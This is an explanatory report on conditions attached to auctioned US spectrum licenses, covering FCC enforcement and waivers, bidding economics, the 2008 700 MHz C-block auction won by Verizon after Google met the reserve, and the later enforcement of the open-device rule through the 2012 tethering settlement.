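# Open-access and build-out conditions on auctioned spectrum licenses

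## How conditions are attached to a spectrum license and enforced

Radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that carries mobile calls, broadcasts, Wi-Fi and radar. Transmitters that use the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so governments license who may transmit where. Since the 1990s, many governments have auctioned the most valuable licenses, often with conditions attached. The buyer of a mobile license may have to admit other companies' phones to its network, give police and firefighters priority on it, or cover a stated share of the population by a stated date. Bidders allow for these conditions when they decide what to pay, so a buyer who later escapes one keeps whatever discount it won. How governments handle conditions after the sale therefore affects public money as well as phone service.

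### What a license permits

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), an independent agency, manages the spectrum used by companies and state and local governments. An office in the Department of Commerce manages the frequencies that federal agencies use. *Telecommunications* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, divides spectrum management into allocation and assignment. Allocation reserves a band for a type of service, such as 88 to 108 megahertz for FM radio. Assignment gives one user a license for part of a band. The FCC also issues service rules for most bands. These rules set who may hold a license, what services the holder may offer and at what power, and often what the holder must build.

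A typical mobile license gives its holder exclusive use of a block of frequencies in a defined area. The holder can keep others off the block, choose its own technology and business model, lease the frequencies out, and sell the license if the FCC approves. The Congressional Research Service's *Spectrum Policy in the Age of Broadband* notes that the holder does not own the spectrum. Most wireless licenses last at most ten years and lapse unless the holder applies for renewal on time, under the federal rule *Termination of authorizations* (eCFR). The holder's duties are part of the license's terms.

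### From hearings to auctions

From 1934 to 1984, the FCC mostly chose between rival applicants in comparative hearings, where each argued that it deserved the license. Critics found the hearings slow, costly and opaque, and losers often went to court. From 1984 to 1993, the FCC chose winners by lottery. This was quicker, but the FCC told Congress that some winners had no intention of serving the public and wanted only to resell their licenses at a windfall profit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Federal Communications Commission's Spectrum Auction Authority* (2026). It could take years for a license to reach a company able to use it.

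Congress authorized auctions in August 1993, partly to stop this profiteering and partly to keep companies from holding spectrum unused. The law gave the FCC 210 days to write regulations, and the agency adopted its *Second Report and Order* (1994) on the last day, March 8, 1994. The first auction followed in July. The FCC calculated that the average time from application to award fell to 233 days, from 720 under hearings and 412 under lotteries, according to RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*. The Congressional Budget Office put receipts for 1994 to 1996 at $8.0 billion.

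An auction limits profiteering because the public collects much of the value that a lottery winner would have kept. It does less to prevent warehousing. Economists whose work GAO reviewed treat the auction payment as a sunk cost, which has no bearing on which towers are worth building once the company has paid it. GAO found this reassuring because it means that high bids do not reduce investment in networks. But by the same reasoning, a high bid gives the winner no reason to serve a county where service would lose money. Critics of exclusive licenses also told GAO that a company might buy spectrum simply to keep it from a competitor. GAO's panel of experts disagreed about how auctions affect investment, with eight saying they raise it, seven saying they lower it, and five seeing no effect. The 1993 system therefore paired the auction with build-out requirements, which require the winner to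 build a network and offer service by a deadline.

### Rules first, then bids

The FCC proposes rules for a band, takes comments and adopts a final version before it opens the bidding. It gave its reason for setting requirements first in *Connect America Fund, ETC Annual Reports and Certifications, Rural Broadband Experiments* (2016), which set up an auction of rural broadband subsidies. Bidding is likely to be more efficient, the FCC said, if bidders know beforehand what performance standard they must meet. The same reasoning applies to spectrum licenses, because bidders need to know a license's conditions to work out what to bid.

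A recent sale shows how the FCC sets auction rules and how companies lobby over them. In December 2024 Congress ordered the FCC to auction leftover licenses in a band known as AWS-3. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Spectrum* (2026), the FCC proposed rules in February 2025, adopted them that July and set June 2, 2026 for the start of bidding. The FCC had proposed to let tribes obtain licenses before the auction without bidding, but dropped the idea after large carriers objected that it could affect the timing and the proceeds. EchoStar, a satellite and wireless company, wanted to keep the rules of the band's first auction to draw a wide field of bidders. It had a financial stake in the proceeds because two bidders controlled by DISH, which EchoStar later acquired, had defaulted on 197 of these licenses. A defaulting bidder owes the difference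 if the next sale brings in less, plus a penalty.

The conditions that the FCC and its foreign counterparts write into such rules fall mostly into three kinds.

An access duty requires the license holder to let others use its network. The best-known American example is the open-device rule on the upper C block of the 700 MHz band, which requires the licensee to admit any compatible device or application and bars it from locking its handsets. A wholesale obligation goes further by requiring the holder to sell network capacity to other companies, which then serve the public. The open-device rule is meant to promote competition in handsets and software, and the wholesale obligation is meant to promote it in phone service.

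The government uses other conditions to try to obtain a service for a specific public user, usually communications for police, fire and ambulance crews, from a commercial network instead of paying for a separate one. The 700 MHz auction, which closed on March 18, 2008 and grossed about $19.6 billion, introduced a condition of this kind alongside the open-access requirement. The Congressional Research Service (2008) described the two as new business models that departed from past policy.

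Build-out requirements, which Europeans usually call coverage obligations, are the oldest and most common of the three. They are meant to prevent warehousing and to bring service to places that a profit-seeking company would reach late or not at all.

### What a condition does to the price

Suppose a license is worth V to each of several competing companies, and a condition would cost its holder C. Competition raises bids until winning brings no extra profit. If everyone expects the condition to stay in force, the price settles near V − C. If bidders expect the regulator to lift it with probability p, their expected cost is only (1 − p)C, so the price settles near V − (1 − p)C.

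In this example, V is $1,000 million and C is $200 million. The last two columns show what the holder gains or loses relative to the price it paid.

| What bidders expect | Winning bid | If the duty binds | If relief comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The duty will bind (p = 0) | $800 million | 0 | +$200 million |
| Even odds of relief (p = 0.5) | $900 million | −$100 million | +$100 million |
| Certain relief (p = 1) | $1,000 million | −$200 million | 0 |

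If relief from the duty comes as a surprise, the license holder gains the whole $200 million, because it bought at a discount for a burden it never carries and the Treasury cannot collect the difference. If every bidder expected the relief, the holder gains nothing, because competition had already raised the auction price to the full amount, which the Treasury collected. The people the duty was meant to serve lose in both cases. If the duty was worth $300 million to them, surprise relief costs the public that benefit and also leaves the Treasury $200 million short.

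On the day after the auction, relief from the conditions is worth $200 million to the winner whatever it paid, so the incentive to petition is the same in every row. In the bottom row, a winner that fails to get relief also loses money and can truthfully plead hardship.

Bidders will differ in their estimates of p, the chance of relief. If one company puts it at zero and another at 80 percent, the first will bid up to $800 million and the second up to $960 million, so the second wins at a little over $800 million. When a condition might not be enforced, the auction thus favors the company most confident of avoiding it, at a price set by rivals who expected to comply.

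The arithmetic assumes several bidders with similar costs. With only one or two, the price can fall well below V − C for reasons unrelated to the duty, so a low price alone does not measure what a condition cost. This applies to the 2008 C block, which sold cheaply for its size while carrying the open-device rule. A license may also go unsold if the seller sets a reserve price, the lowest total of bids it will accept. If the seller in the example had set a reserve of $850 million, bidders who expected the duty to bind would have stopped at $800 million and the license would not have sold.

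### How the FCC enforces a condition

License termination, the harshest enforcement tool, is automatic on paper. Under the eCFR's *Construction and coverage requirements*, a licensee that misses its construction deadline loses all or part of its license on that date, depending on the service rules for the band, without any specific action by the FCC. In practice, the FCC relies on licensees' own filings to identify missed deadlines. A licensee that has built must file a notice within 15 days of the deadline. The FCC programmed its licensing database to treat the deadline as missed and start the termination process when it receives neither a notice nor a request for more time. A company that files a notice without having built its network does not trigger this process, so someone has to check whether the network was built.

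Service rules can also shorten a license's term when the holder misses an interim deadline, as the FCC's 700 MHz rules do. The license then comes up for renewal sooner, but the penalty doesn't cut off existing customers.

An access duty has no completion date, so the tools used to enforce build-out deadlines don't suit it. If a carrier locks phones that it should leave open, somebody must complain or investigate, and the FCC must then choose a sanction. It may revoke the license under section 312 of the Communications Act, but if the carrier has millions of subscribers, that would punish them too. The FCC usually chooses either a fine, which the statute calls a forfeiture, or a consent decree, in which the company agrees to pay money or take on new duties and the agency closes the case. How much a company will concede in a consent decree depends partly on the fine it fears it would otherwise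 face.

### Ways out

A licensee that expects to miss a deadline can request an extension if it files before the deadline passes. It must show that it lost a site involuntarily or that another cause beyond its control delayed it. Delays from failing to raise money, obtain an antenna site or order equipment in time do not qualify. A pending sale of the license does not qualify either, and a buyer cannot get an extension just to finish what the seller failed to build.

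A waiver offers broader relief by excusing one licensee from a rule that still applies to everyone else. The FCC's general standard is "good cause", which courts have read to require special circumstances and a benefit to the public interest. For wireless licenses, the eCFR's *Waivers* gives two alternative tests. The applicant must show either that enforcing the rule in its case would not serve the rule's purpose and a waiver would be in the public interest, or that unusual facts would make enforcement inequitable, unduly burdensome or contrary to the public interest, or leave the applicant no reasonable alternative. The FCC applied the same tests in 2024 to a county's request concerning a ten-watt limit on a transmitter.

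The agency may waive specific requirements of its rules, so a company that fails the strict test for an extension can ask for a waiver of the deadline instead. The agency may also grant a waiver on its own motion, and it can choose whether to invite public comment. Whether it grants a waiver depends largely on how the commissioners at the time interpret "public interest" and "unduly burdensome". In the price example, p therefore depends far more on the waiver rule than on the extension rule.

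The FCC can also rewrite the condition for all holders through a new rulemaking, which takes longer and requires public notice. If a holder sells its license, the duty and its deadline pass to the buyer, but the FCC must approve the transfer, and both sides can use the approval process to reopen the terms.

### The 2026 ruling on fines

In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.*, decided on June 4, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court settled the legal status of FCC fines. The case did not involve auctions. The FCC had concluded that AT&T and Verizon failed to protect customers' location data, and in 2024 it assessed penalties of roughly $57 million and $47 million. Both companies paid and then challenged the orders, arguing that the agency had denied them the jury trial that the Seventh Amendment guarantees. One appeals court agreed with AT&T, and another ruled against Verizon.

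To fine a company, the FCC first sends a notice of apparent liability, the company answers in writing, and the FCC then issues a forfeiture order. If the company does not pay, the FCC may refer the matter to the Justice Department, which may sue within five years. That suit is a trial *de novo*, in which the government must prove its case to a jury as if the FCC had never found any facts.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for eight justices, held that this arrangement is constitutional because the order creates no obligation to pay. The FCC cannot seize assets to collect a fine, and an unpaid fine accrues no interest or penalties. The agency also cannot hold an unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. It can consider the underlying conduct, but the company can then dispute that conduct afresh. The Court contrasted these orders with the penalties it struck down in 2024 in *SEC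 v. Jarkesy*, which the securities regulator could enforce immediately, for instance by garnishing wages.

Justice Thomas, dissenting, accepted this reading for future cases but would have granted the two carriers relief. He pointed out that the orders had told them to pay within thirty days and that, when they paid, no carrier had ever received a jury trial in a collection suit. The majority left open whether the carriers could recover their money by arguing that the orders misled them.

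The FCC thus kept its power to issue fines, because a company need not pay one until the Justice Department sues and wins. The effect on license conditions is probably uneven. The opinion concerned fines and left automatic license termination in place, so the main penalty for missing a build-out deadline remains. Access duties depend more on fines and on settlements reached under the threat of fines, and a carrier considering a settlement can now give that threat less weight because the Justice Department might not sue.

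### Honored, enforced, bid away

A condition is *honored* if the license holder did what it required, by the deadline, for the people it was meant to serve. A filing that reports compliance is evidence that the holder honored the condition, but does not prove it.

A condition is *enforced* if the license holder failed to meet it and the government ended the license, shortened its term, or made the company pay. An uncollected fine does not count. A settlement counts to the extent that it restores the duty or replaces it with a comparable one. A condition can be enforced without being met, since terminating a license leaves its area unserved until someone else builds there.

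A condition is *bid away* if the public loses its benefit through the auction. This happens when no bidder meets the reserve price with the duty attached, or when the winner pays less because of the duty and later escapes it. The second case is the top row of the table followed by relief, and proving it requires evidence about both the price and the waiver. If bidders foresaw the relief and paid in full, the condition still failed, but the Treasury collected what the duty would have cost them.

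## The 2008 C-block auction and the price of openness

Congress ordered American television stations to stop analog broadcasting by February 17, 2009, which freed channels 52 to 69 for other uses. Signals at these frequencies, 698 to 806 megahertz, travel far, so one tower can cover at least four times the area of a conventional cell tower, according to Nadin (2008) in Caltech's magazine. The FCC had already sold part of the band, and it split most of the rest into five blocks, A to E, for an auction in early 2008. The C block was the largest, with 22 megahertz in twelve regional licenses. It was also the only block with the open-device rule, so its price became the main evidence in a dispute about what such a rule costs.

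### Two of Google's four requests

The Public Interest Spectrum Coalition, a group of consumer and advocacy organizations, told the FCC in 2007 that mobile carriers limited bandwidth and phone features to protect their wired broadband business. Skype, the internet-calling company, had petitioned that February for a right to attach any harmless device to a mobile network and run any application on it. Both relied on *Carterfone*, the 1968 FCC decision that opened the wired telephone network to outside equipment. The carriers replied that *Carterfone* had dealt with a monopoly, while mobile companies competed, and that their restrictions protected the network.

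Google wanted more than open devices. Google (2007) asked the FCC to attach four conditions to the licenses:

- open applications: customers may run any software or content they like;
- open devices: customers may use any handset on any network;
- open services: resellers may buy capacity from the licensee at wholesale, on nondiscriminatory terms;
- open networks: internet providers and others may interconnect with the licensee's network wherever that is technically feasible.

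On July 20, 2007, Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, wrote to the FCC's chairman that Google would bid at least $4.6 billion, the reserve price in the FCC's draft rules, if the agency adopted all four conditions. In a blog post, Google (2007) presented the pledge as an answer to people who said openness would devalue the spectrum.

The FCC (2007) adopted an order on July 31 that granted the first two requests, for the C block only, and refused the wholesale and interconnection requirements. It found that phones with Wi-Fi were largely unavailable in the United States for reasons that seemed unrelated to running a network. It also found that most customers could not tell when a carrier was blocking an application, so they could not punish the carrier by switching. But it considered the mobile market competitive, and it rejected Google's argument that new entrants needed wholesale access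 to overcome the incumbents' advantages. It limited the openness requirements to one block so that it could watch the effects before going further. It chose the C block because the block was large enough to attract manufacturers, there would be no existing customers to disrupt, and bidders would know about the requirements in advance.

Besides banning locked handsets, the rule forbids a C-block licensee to disable phone features or block services that compete with its own. The licensee may not hold outside devices to stricter standards than its own or charge customers extra for using them. It may still refuse a device that would harm the network or that uses a different radio technology. Accepting a phone that works on several bands does not oblige it to apply the rule to its other bands. The FCC (2007) also explained in its Federal Register summary that once a complainant makes a plausible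 initial case, the licensee must prove that its standards are reasonable. The FCC promised to rule on complaints within 180 days.

Verizon Wireless raised the most legal objections. It argued that the open-access duty would reduce the value of the spectrum, contrary to the auction statute's aim of recovering that value for the public, and would violate the company's freedom of speech. The FCC answered that the statute's aim is to recover "a portion" of the value, balanced against other goals. It also doubted that locking a phone counts as speech. AT&T had opposed open access too, but by late July it accepted a limited version as a way for newcomers to test a different business model. Verizon Wireless and the industry's trade group, CTIA, each challenged the rule in court and later withdrew. Other parties asked the FCC to reconsider its decisions on the band, including the open-device rule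 and its refusal to require wholesale access. The FCC (2013) denied or dismissed those requests more than five years later.

### What would have happened if bids fell short

The FCC would keep the open-access rule on the C-block licenses only if bids reached the reserve price. Otherwise, it would auction the licenses again without the rule, a procedure called a contingent re-auction.

1. The FCC set a reserve for the block as a whole, based on what similar licenses had fetched in a 2006 auction of higher frequencies known as AWS-1. The figure was $4,637,854,000.
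2. It offered the licenses with the open-device rule in Auction 73. If the high bids together reached the reserve, the winners would take the licenses with the duty.
3. If the bids fell short, the FCC would sell nothing in the block and would hold Auction 76 as soon as possible. The open-device rule would disappear and the total reserve would stay the same.
4. The FCC would also redraw the block for Auction 76, splitting it into 12 megahertz in 176 medium-sized areas and 10 megahertz in the original twelve regions.
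5. Only bidders that had qualified for Auction 73 could take part in Auction 76. The FCC told companies interested only in the second sale that they still had to apply for both, select a license in the first, and pay a deposit to cover it.

The A, B and E blocks had a similar fallback with easier build-out requirements. The D block, with its public-safety duty, had none.

Frontline Wireless, a would-be entrant, objected that dropping the open-access rule after low bids would let revenue decide policy, which the auction statute forbids. The FCC replied that if carriers would not pay a conservative reserve price, the rule must interfere with running a network more than the agency had predicted, and the agency would have misjudged the public interest. This reply works only if companies bid what the licenses are worth to them. A carrier willing to pay the reserve might not bid because it hopes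 to buy the same frequencies later without the rule, and the FCC would then mistake its tactics for evidence that the rule interferes with running a network.

### How Google met the reserve and lost the auction

Bidding opened on January 24, 2008. The FCC concealed who was bidding on what, but Google had announced in November 2007 that it would apply to bid. In that announcement, *Who's going to win spectrum auction*, Sacca (2007) wrote that consumers would benefit no matter who won the C block, as long as bidding met the reserve price.

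The FCC allowed package bids on the C block, so a company could make one all-or-nothing offer for the eight licenses that covered the fifty states. The FCC wanted to help a new national competitor, which might otherwise pay for part of a network and fail to win the rest. A package bid led if it at least matched the total of the high bids on the separate licenses. Google was the only company to bid on the package. Brusco, Lopomo and Marx (2008) used the bidding records to reconstruct what followed in *The "Google Effect" in the FCC's 700 MHz Auction*.

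| Round | Google's bid for the fifty states | Other C-block bidding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,038 million | Smaller carriers bid on single regions |
| 2–5 | Raised each round, to $2,151 million | Smaller carriers keep bidding |
| 6 | No bid | Bids on single regions overtake the package |
| 7 | $2,554 million | Google retakes the lead |
| 8–13 | Raised four times, to $4,294 million | Last of the early regional bids, in round 9 |
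| 14–16 | No bid | None |
| 17 | $4,714 million | Google's bid passes the reserve |
| 18–26 | No bid | AT&T, Qualcomm and Cox bid on single regions |
| 27–30 | No bid | Verizon Wireless overtakes the package |

The pause before round 17 let Google meet the reserve with a smaller bid. Its round 13 bid was about $343 million below the reserve, and its minimum bid in round 14 would have been $4,866 million. The FCC's formula reduced the required increase when bidding on a block slowed. Google waited three rounds and then bid $4,713,823,000, which was $152 million less than the round 14 minimum and only $76 million above the reserve. To outsiders, the bidding seemed to have stalled, and it was unclear until that morning whether the open-access rule would survive, as Fortune's *Google gets its way with new wireless network* (2008) reported that day.

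After the auction, Google lawyers Whitt and Faber (2008) confirmed in *Cone of silence (finally) lifts on the spectrum auction* that Google's top priority had been to reach the reserve price. They wrote that the company raised its own bid in ten rounds although "no one was bidding against us". No other company was bidding on the whole package, but nine were bidding on its parts, and in round 6 their bids pushed Google out of the lead.

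Verizon Wireless placed its first C-block bids in round 27, on the morning of February 4, and finished that day. It did not have enough bidding units to bid on the whole country at once. A bidder's deposit determined how many units it had, and each license on which it led tied up some of them. Verizon had 306 million units, but its leading bids on 343 A- and B-block licenses tied up 180 million. A regional C-block bid tied up no units while Google's package bid still led, so Verizon could reuse the same units in later rounds. It bid on two regions in round 27, two more in round 29, and the other four in round 30. The round 30 bids raised the regional total about $30 million above Google's offer, and all of Verizon's C-block bids took the lead at the same time.

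Verizon now held more than its limit and could not respond to any challenge unless it withdrew bids elsewhere. According to a trade-press report that Brusco and colleagues cite, only Google and the satellite company EchoStar had enough units left to challenge Verizon, and neither did. Verizon won seven of the eight licenses for $4.74 billion. Triad 700 took Alaska for $1.8 million.

The open-device rule thus bound Verizon, and Google won no license. Google's main expense was the interest it lost while the FCC held its $287 million deposit. Brusco and colleagues estimated this interest at about $13 million. Google also risked having to pay $4.7 billion for a national license if nobody outbid it. Whitt and Faber wrote that Google was prepared to buy the license for somewhat more than the reserve price. It could also have tried to resell it.

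### How bidders can exploit a contingent re-auction

Brusco and colleagues modeled such an auction and showed how a carrier could have blocked the open-access rule and how an outsider could preserve it. A hypothetical case with two carriers and a reserve price of $4.6 billion illustrates this.

| | Value without the duty | Value with the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier 1 | $6,000 million | $5,200 million |
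| Carrier 2 | $5,300 million | $4,500 million |

Only Carrier 1 will pay the reserve with the duty attached. If it bids, it gets a license worth $5,200 million to it for $4,600 million and gains $600 million. If it does not bid, the first auction fails and the duty is dropped. Carrier 1 then wins the second auction at about $5,300 million, the price at which Carrier 2 drops out, and gains $700 million. Because this gain is larger, Carrier 1 does not bid in the first auction.

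In general, let r be the reserve price, l₁ the first carrier's value with the duty, and h₁ and h₂ the two carriers' values without it. When no rival will pay r with the duty, the first carrier holds out if its profit in the second auction, h₁ − h₂, is greater than its profit in the first, l₁ − r.

The FCC would have taken the lack of bids as proof that the duty was too costly, although a willing buyer existed. A lower reserve of $4,400 million would have prevented this, because Carrier 2 would have bought the license with the duty at that price, and Carrier 1 would have lost it by waiting. Whether the public loses depends on how much the duty is worth to it. If the duty is worth $1,000 million, a sale with the duty at the original reserve gives the public $5,600 million in money and benefits, compared with $5,300 million from the second auction.

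The model then adds a bidder like Google, which has no use for the license but profits if the winner must provide open access. This bidder offers exactly the reserve price, which rules out a second auction. Carrier 1 can no longer gain by waiting, so it outbids the outsider. The outsider has secured the open-access requirement for almost nothing, and the Treasury receives $700 million less than the second auction would have raised.

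Suppose instead that no carrier would pay more than $4,400 million for the spectrum with the duty. The outsider could still buy it at $4,600 million and resell it at a loss of $200 million, and would do so if openness were worth more than $200 million to it. It would not bid above the reserve in either case. The model therefore predicts that Google would either stay out or bid up to the reserve and stop, and Google stopped at the reserve.

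It is harder to tell whether the large carriers were holding out. AT&T, Qualcomm and Verizon made no C-block bids in the first seventeen rounds, and AT&T made one in the next round, which fits the theory. But Verizon waited another ten rounds while prices in other blocks climbed. Holding out would also have been risky, since Auction 76 would have broken up the large block and Google had given everyone reason to expect it would meet the reserve.

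The model simplifies by assuming a single license, bidders who know each other's values, a smooth resale market, and a duty that nobody can change after the sale. The last assumption is doubtful for any license whose holder can petition for a waiver.

*The Economics of Contingent Re-Auctions*, a fuller theoretical paper by the same economists, drops the assumption about known values and proposes an alternative called the exclusive buyer mechanism. Companies bid for a license without the duty. The winner then chooses between paying its bid for that license and accepting the duty at a discount set by the seller. It will accept the duty if complying costs less than the discount. No company can hold out for a second auction, and only the buyer can decide whether the license carries the duty, so Google could not have imposed openness on Verizon for $13 million. However, the public loses the duty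 whenever complying would cost the winner more than the discount.

### What the price gap measures

The usual way to compare licenses of different sizes is the price per MHz-pop, which is the winning bid divided by the product of the number of megahertz and the number of people in the license area. Brusco and colleagues calculated final prices of $1.17 for the A block, $2.70 for the B block and $0.77 for the C block, using the fifty states' population of 281.4 million.

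The three prices for the A, B and C blocks don't cover the E block, but its price can be estimated from the auction total. The FCC reported winning bids of $19.12 billion, which excludes a $472 million offer for the D block that fell short of its reserve. Subtracting the amounts implied by the three prices leaves about $1.3 billion for the E block, or roughly $0.75 per MHz-pop.

After the auction, AT&T argued that it had paid the B-block price to avoid the open-device rule, and that the rule had therefore cost the Treasury nearly $1.90 per MHz-pop, the difference between the B-block and C-block prices. Over the C block's 22 megahertz nationwide, that difference comes to about $12 billion, two and a half times what the block sold for. But the A block, which did not carry the rule either, sold for $1.53 per MHz-pop less than the B block, nearly four fifths of the difference that AT&T attributed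 to openness. The E block, also without the rule, sold for about as little as the C block, but its frequencies were unpaired and so less convenient for two-way service.

The A block is the better comparison because it had paired frequencies and its license areas were closer in size to the C block's. The price gap between the A and C blocks is $0.40 per MHz-pop, or about $2.5 billion. Brusco and colleagues instead compared prices when Verizon changed blocks. After round 26, the A and B blocks averaged $1.86 and the C block stood at $0.76. They infer that Verizon valued a C-block license at roughly $1.10 less per MHz-pop because of all the differences between the blocks, including openness, which would amount to $6.8 billion. Because the estimates range from $2.5 billion to $12 billion depending on the block or moment chosen, the other differences between the blocks need a closer look.

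Harold Feld, a lawyer who represented the Public Interest Spectrum Coalition, gave Congress several other explanations. In *Oversight of the Federal Communications Commission* (Feld, 2008), he compared the B block to retail goods and the C block to bulk goods. A buyer of a small B-block license could pick a valuable city, while a C-block buyer also had to take the countryside around it. The 2006 auction can help test this explanation because it had licenses of all three sizes and no open-device rule. The 2006 column below shows the bids listed in the FCC's order divided by the same 281.4 million people.

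| License areas | 2006 price per MHz-pop | 2008 price per MHz-pop | 2008 block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (734 areas) | $0.40 | $2.70 | B |
| Medium (176 areas) | $0.53 | $1.17 | A |
| Large (12 regions) | $0.74 | $0.77 | C |

The largest licenses cost the most per MHz-pop in 2006 but the least in 2008, so license size alone is a poor explanation for the low C-block price. If large licenses had kept their 2006 premium over medium ones, the C block would have sold for about $1.64 per MHz-pop. This counts against Feld's argument and leaves open the possibility that the open-device rule lowered the price.

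But the demand for small licenses had changed. The B block lay next to frequencies the FCC had already sold in the same small areas, and AT&T had recently bought licenses from a company called Aloha. Feld suggested that AT&T was filling holes in its coverage. Such a company would pay far more for a particular city than for a region that included it. This would explain why the B block sold for more than twice as much as the A block, but it does little to explain why the A block sold for more than the C block.

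Build-out requirements don't explain the gap well either. C-block licensees had to cover shares of the population, while A- and B-block licensees had to cover shares of the land, which is usually harder. The FCC treated population targets as the easier alternative for a re-auction. In theory, the C block's build-out rules should have raised its price. Feld countered that small licenses were cheaper to build out, which may be true of a compact city but not of the many rural areas in the B block.

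Package bidding is a stronger explanation. Google's package bid held the C-block price at $0.76 from round 17 to round 29, while the B-block price rose from $1.25 to $2.66. During those rounds, a company that wanted one region could not take the lead unless others bid enough on the remaining regions for the combined total to beat Google's package. By the time Verizon beat it alone, most other companies no longer had the bidding units to challenge Verizon. With so little competition left, the price could settle below what the license was worth to Verizon, even with the open-access duty.

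The prices of individual regions also look arbitrary. Verizon paid $1,626 million for the Mississippi Valley and $320 million for the West, although the FCC had set the West's opening bid three and a half times as high as the Mississippi Valley's. Qualcomm had repeatedly raised its own bid on the Mississippi Valley, and Verizon only needed its bids to add up to more than Google's. Feld noted that the Mississippi Valley sold for $2.36 per MHz-pop, close to the B-block average, despite the open-device rule. Given how that bid came about, the price is weak evidence of what the rule cost. He also blamed the low C-block average partly on Alaska and the Pacific, but so few people live there that those regions barely affect the average.

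Feld doubted AT&T's story because AT&T had bid on two C-block regions, the Southeast and the Mississippi Valley, and in his view had been outbid. The bidding records do not fully support this. AT&T bid in rounds 18 and 19 but dropped both bids early, in round 20, before anyone had outbid it on those regions, though Google's package still led overall. AT&T was evidently willing to accept the duty at some price.

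The open-device rule probably lowered the C-block price somewhat. The C block ended about 2 percent above its reserve, while the A block reached roughly twice its reserve and the B block more than six times, and all three reserves were based on the same 2006 auction. No one knows how much of the shortfall was due to openness, because the FCC applied both the open-device rule and package bidding only to the C block. Even a comparison that isolated the rule's effect would have measured only the cost bidders expected after allowing for the chance of relief from the rule.

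### Reserve prices and the incumbents

The Treasury can also receive a lower price without the country being worse off. Feld asked why, if AT&T was right, it would pay almost $2 more per MHz-pop to keep a network closed. He answered that the company expected to recover the money from customers by limiting their choice of phones and charging dollars for ringtones. On that view, the discount is profit that carriers give up when customers gain a choice. Before the auction, the FCC had suggested instead that low bids would reveal real difficulties in running an open network. Either explanation could account for a price gap, and the auction data cannot separate them.

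Feld complained more broadly that concern for revenue had shaped the whole sale. The FCC had refused to bar the largest carriers or give new entrants a bidding credit, and wherever it imposed a public duty, it protected the proceeds with what he called outrageously high reserve prices. AT&T and Verizon spent about $16 billion of the $19 billion total, and no new national broadband competitor appeared. Before the auction, *Assessing the 700 MHz Order Part IV*, a post on the blog Wetmachine, had described the reserves as political insurance for the FCC against the charge that its rules had killed the sale.

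The FCC had answered much of this in its order. Congress had told it to set reserve prices unless they would harm the public interest, and had already assigned about $10.2 billion of the expected proceeds. The agency called its reserve prices conservative because the 700 MHz frequencies reach farther than those it sold in 2006 and would be free of other users. It declined to create a credit for new entrants because few parties had commented on the idea and nobody had defined a new entrant. It saw no need to bar incumbents from a market with several competitors.

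The results support the FCC on one point, that the reserve prices did not decide who won. Bids in the A and B blocks went far above the reserves, and in the C block, a newcomer unable to pay the $4.6 billion reserve could not have outbid Verizon at $4.74 billion. Feld himself argued that the two largest carriers would win any auction they wanted, since they already had networks and customers and gained from keeping spectrum away from rivals. If he was right, lower reserves would not have changed the winners, and only the limits on incumbents that the FCC rejected could have.

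His criticism is stronger when applied to the duty itself. In the model of Brusco and colleagues, a high reserve lets a carrier hold out until a duty is removed. The FCC set the C-block reserve at $4.6 billion and promised to remove the open-device rule if no bidder met it. The consumer groups that had asked for the rule could not afford that price. Google could, and it had a commercial reason to try because phones based on its Android software were due later that year.

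## The open-device rule after the sale, 2008 to 2026

The open-device rule, section 27.16 of the FCC's regulations, has two exceptions. A C-block licensee may refuse anything that fails published technical standards that are reasonably necessary to manage or protect its network, and it may refuse when a law or regulation requires it to. The technical exception gives the licensee considerable discretion, because the licensee publishes the standards itself. According to FindLaw's *Network access requirements for Block C* (2025), the FCC also presumes that a restriction is reasonable if it rests on industry-wide standards. The rule's practical effect depended on how Verizon applied it and on who was willing to challenge Verizon.

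### Verizon's own phones

In September 2007, before the auction, Verizon's lawyers told the FCC that the rule should not require a C-block licensee to allow every lawful application on devices it supplied. This became known as the "two-door" policy. Customers who brought their own device would be able to run what they liked, while those who bought a phone from Verizon could run only what Verizon allowed.

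Google filed its *Petition to Condition Grant* (2008) on May 2, before Verizon had received its licenses, and asked the FCC to reject this reading. It pointed out that the rule forbids a licensee to disable features "on handsets it provides to customers", which plainly means the licensee's own phones. Carriers sold about 95 percent of mobile phones in the United States, so Verizon's exception would have covered nearly everyone on its network. Google wanted the FCC to issue the licenses only if Verizon formally accepted the broader duty.

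The FCC issued the licenses that November and refused Google's request, as RCR Wireless reported in *VZW finally gets 700 MHz assets*. It also declined to say which reading was right. In the *Joint Statement of Commissioners Michael J. Copps and Jonathan S. Adelstein* (2008), two of the five commissioners wrote that they had always expected the winner to keep its own devices open. They believed the rule already required this, but would have preferred the FCC to remove any doubt. In later decisions, the FCC applied the rule to phones Verizon sold.

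### Tethering apps and the 2012 settlement

Verizon opened its fourth-generation (LTE) network on the C block on December 5, 2010. Under its contracts at the time, customers paid a monthly fee for tethering, which means using a phone as a modem for a laptop or tablet. Some cheap or free apps let customers tether without paying the fee. In April 2011 Verizon asked the operator of an app store to hide eleven of these apps from its customers, and the operator complied.

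The operator was Google, according to the advocacy group Free Press (2012). Google had fought for the open-device rule and was best placed to object, but it removed the apps. The public learned of the request from news reports. Free Press then filed a complaint with the FCC on June 6, 2011, as van Schewick recounts in *Complaint of Free Press Against Cellco Partnership d/b/a Verizon Wireless*. The FCC's Enforcement Bureau sent Verizon its first questions four months later.

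The two sides settled on July 31, 2012. The terms of the consent decree appear in the FCC's *Cellco Partnership d/b/a Verizon Wireless* (2012), which uses the carrier's legal name:

- Verizon would pay the Treasury $1.25 million, which the decree called a voluntary contribution.
- It would tell the app store that it no longer objected to the eleven apps.
- Its lawyers would review any communication with an app store about whether an app should be available to its customers.
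- It would train the relevant staff, report any violation within 15 days, and file three compliance reports. These duties would end after 24 months.

The FCC made no finding that Verizon had broken the rule, and it agreed not to use the facts of the case to challenge Verizon's fitness to hold licenses unless new evidence appeared. Verizon denied blocking anything. In a statement quoted by Telecompetitor, it attributed the matter to "an employee's communication with an app store operator".

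The settlement restored most of what customers had lost. A month before signing it, Verizon had stopped charging for tethering on plans with a data limit. Customers on unlimited plans still had to pay, and the FCC accepted this. The case took nearly fourteen months from complaint to decree, well over the 180 days the FCC had promised.

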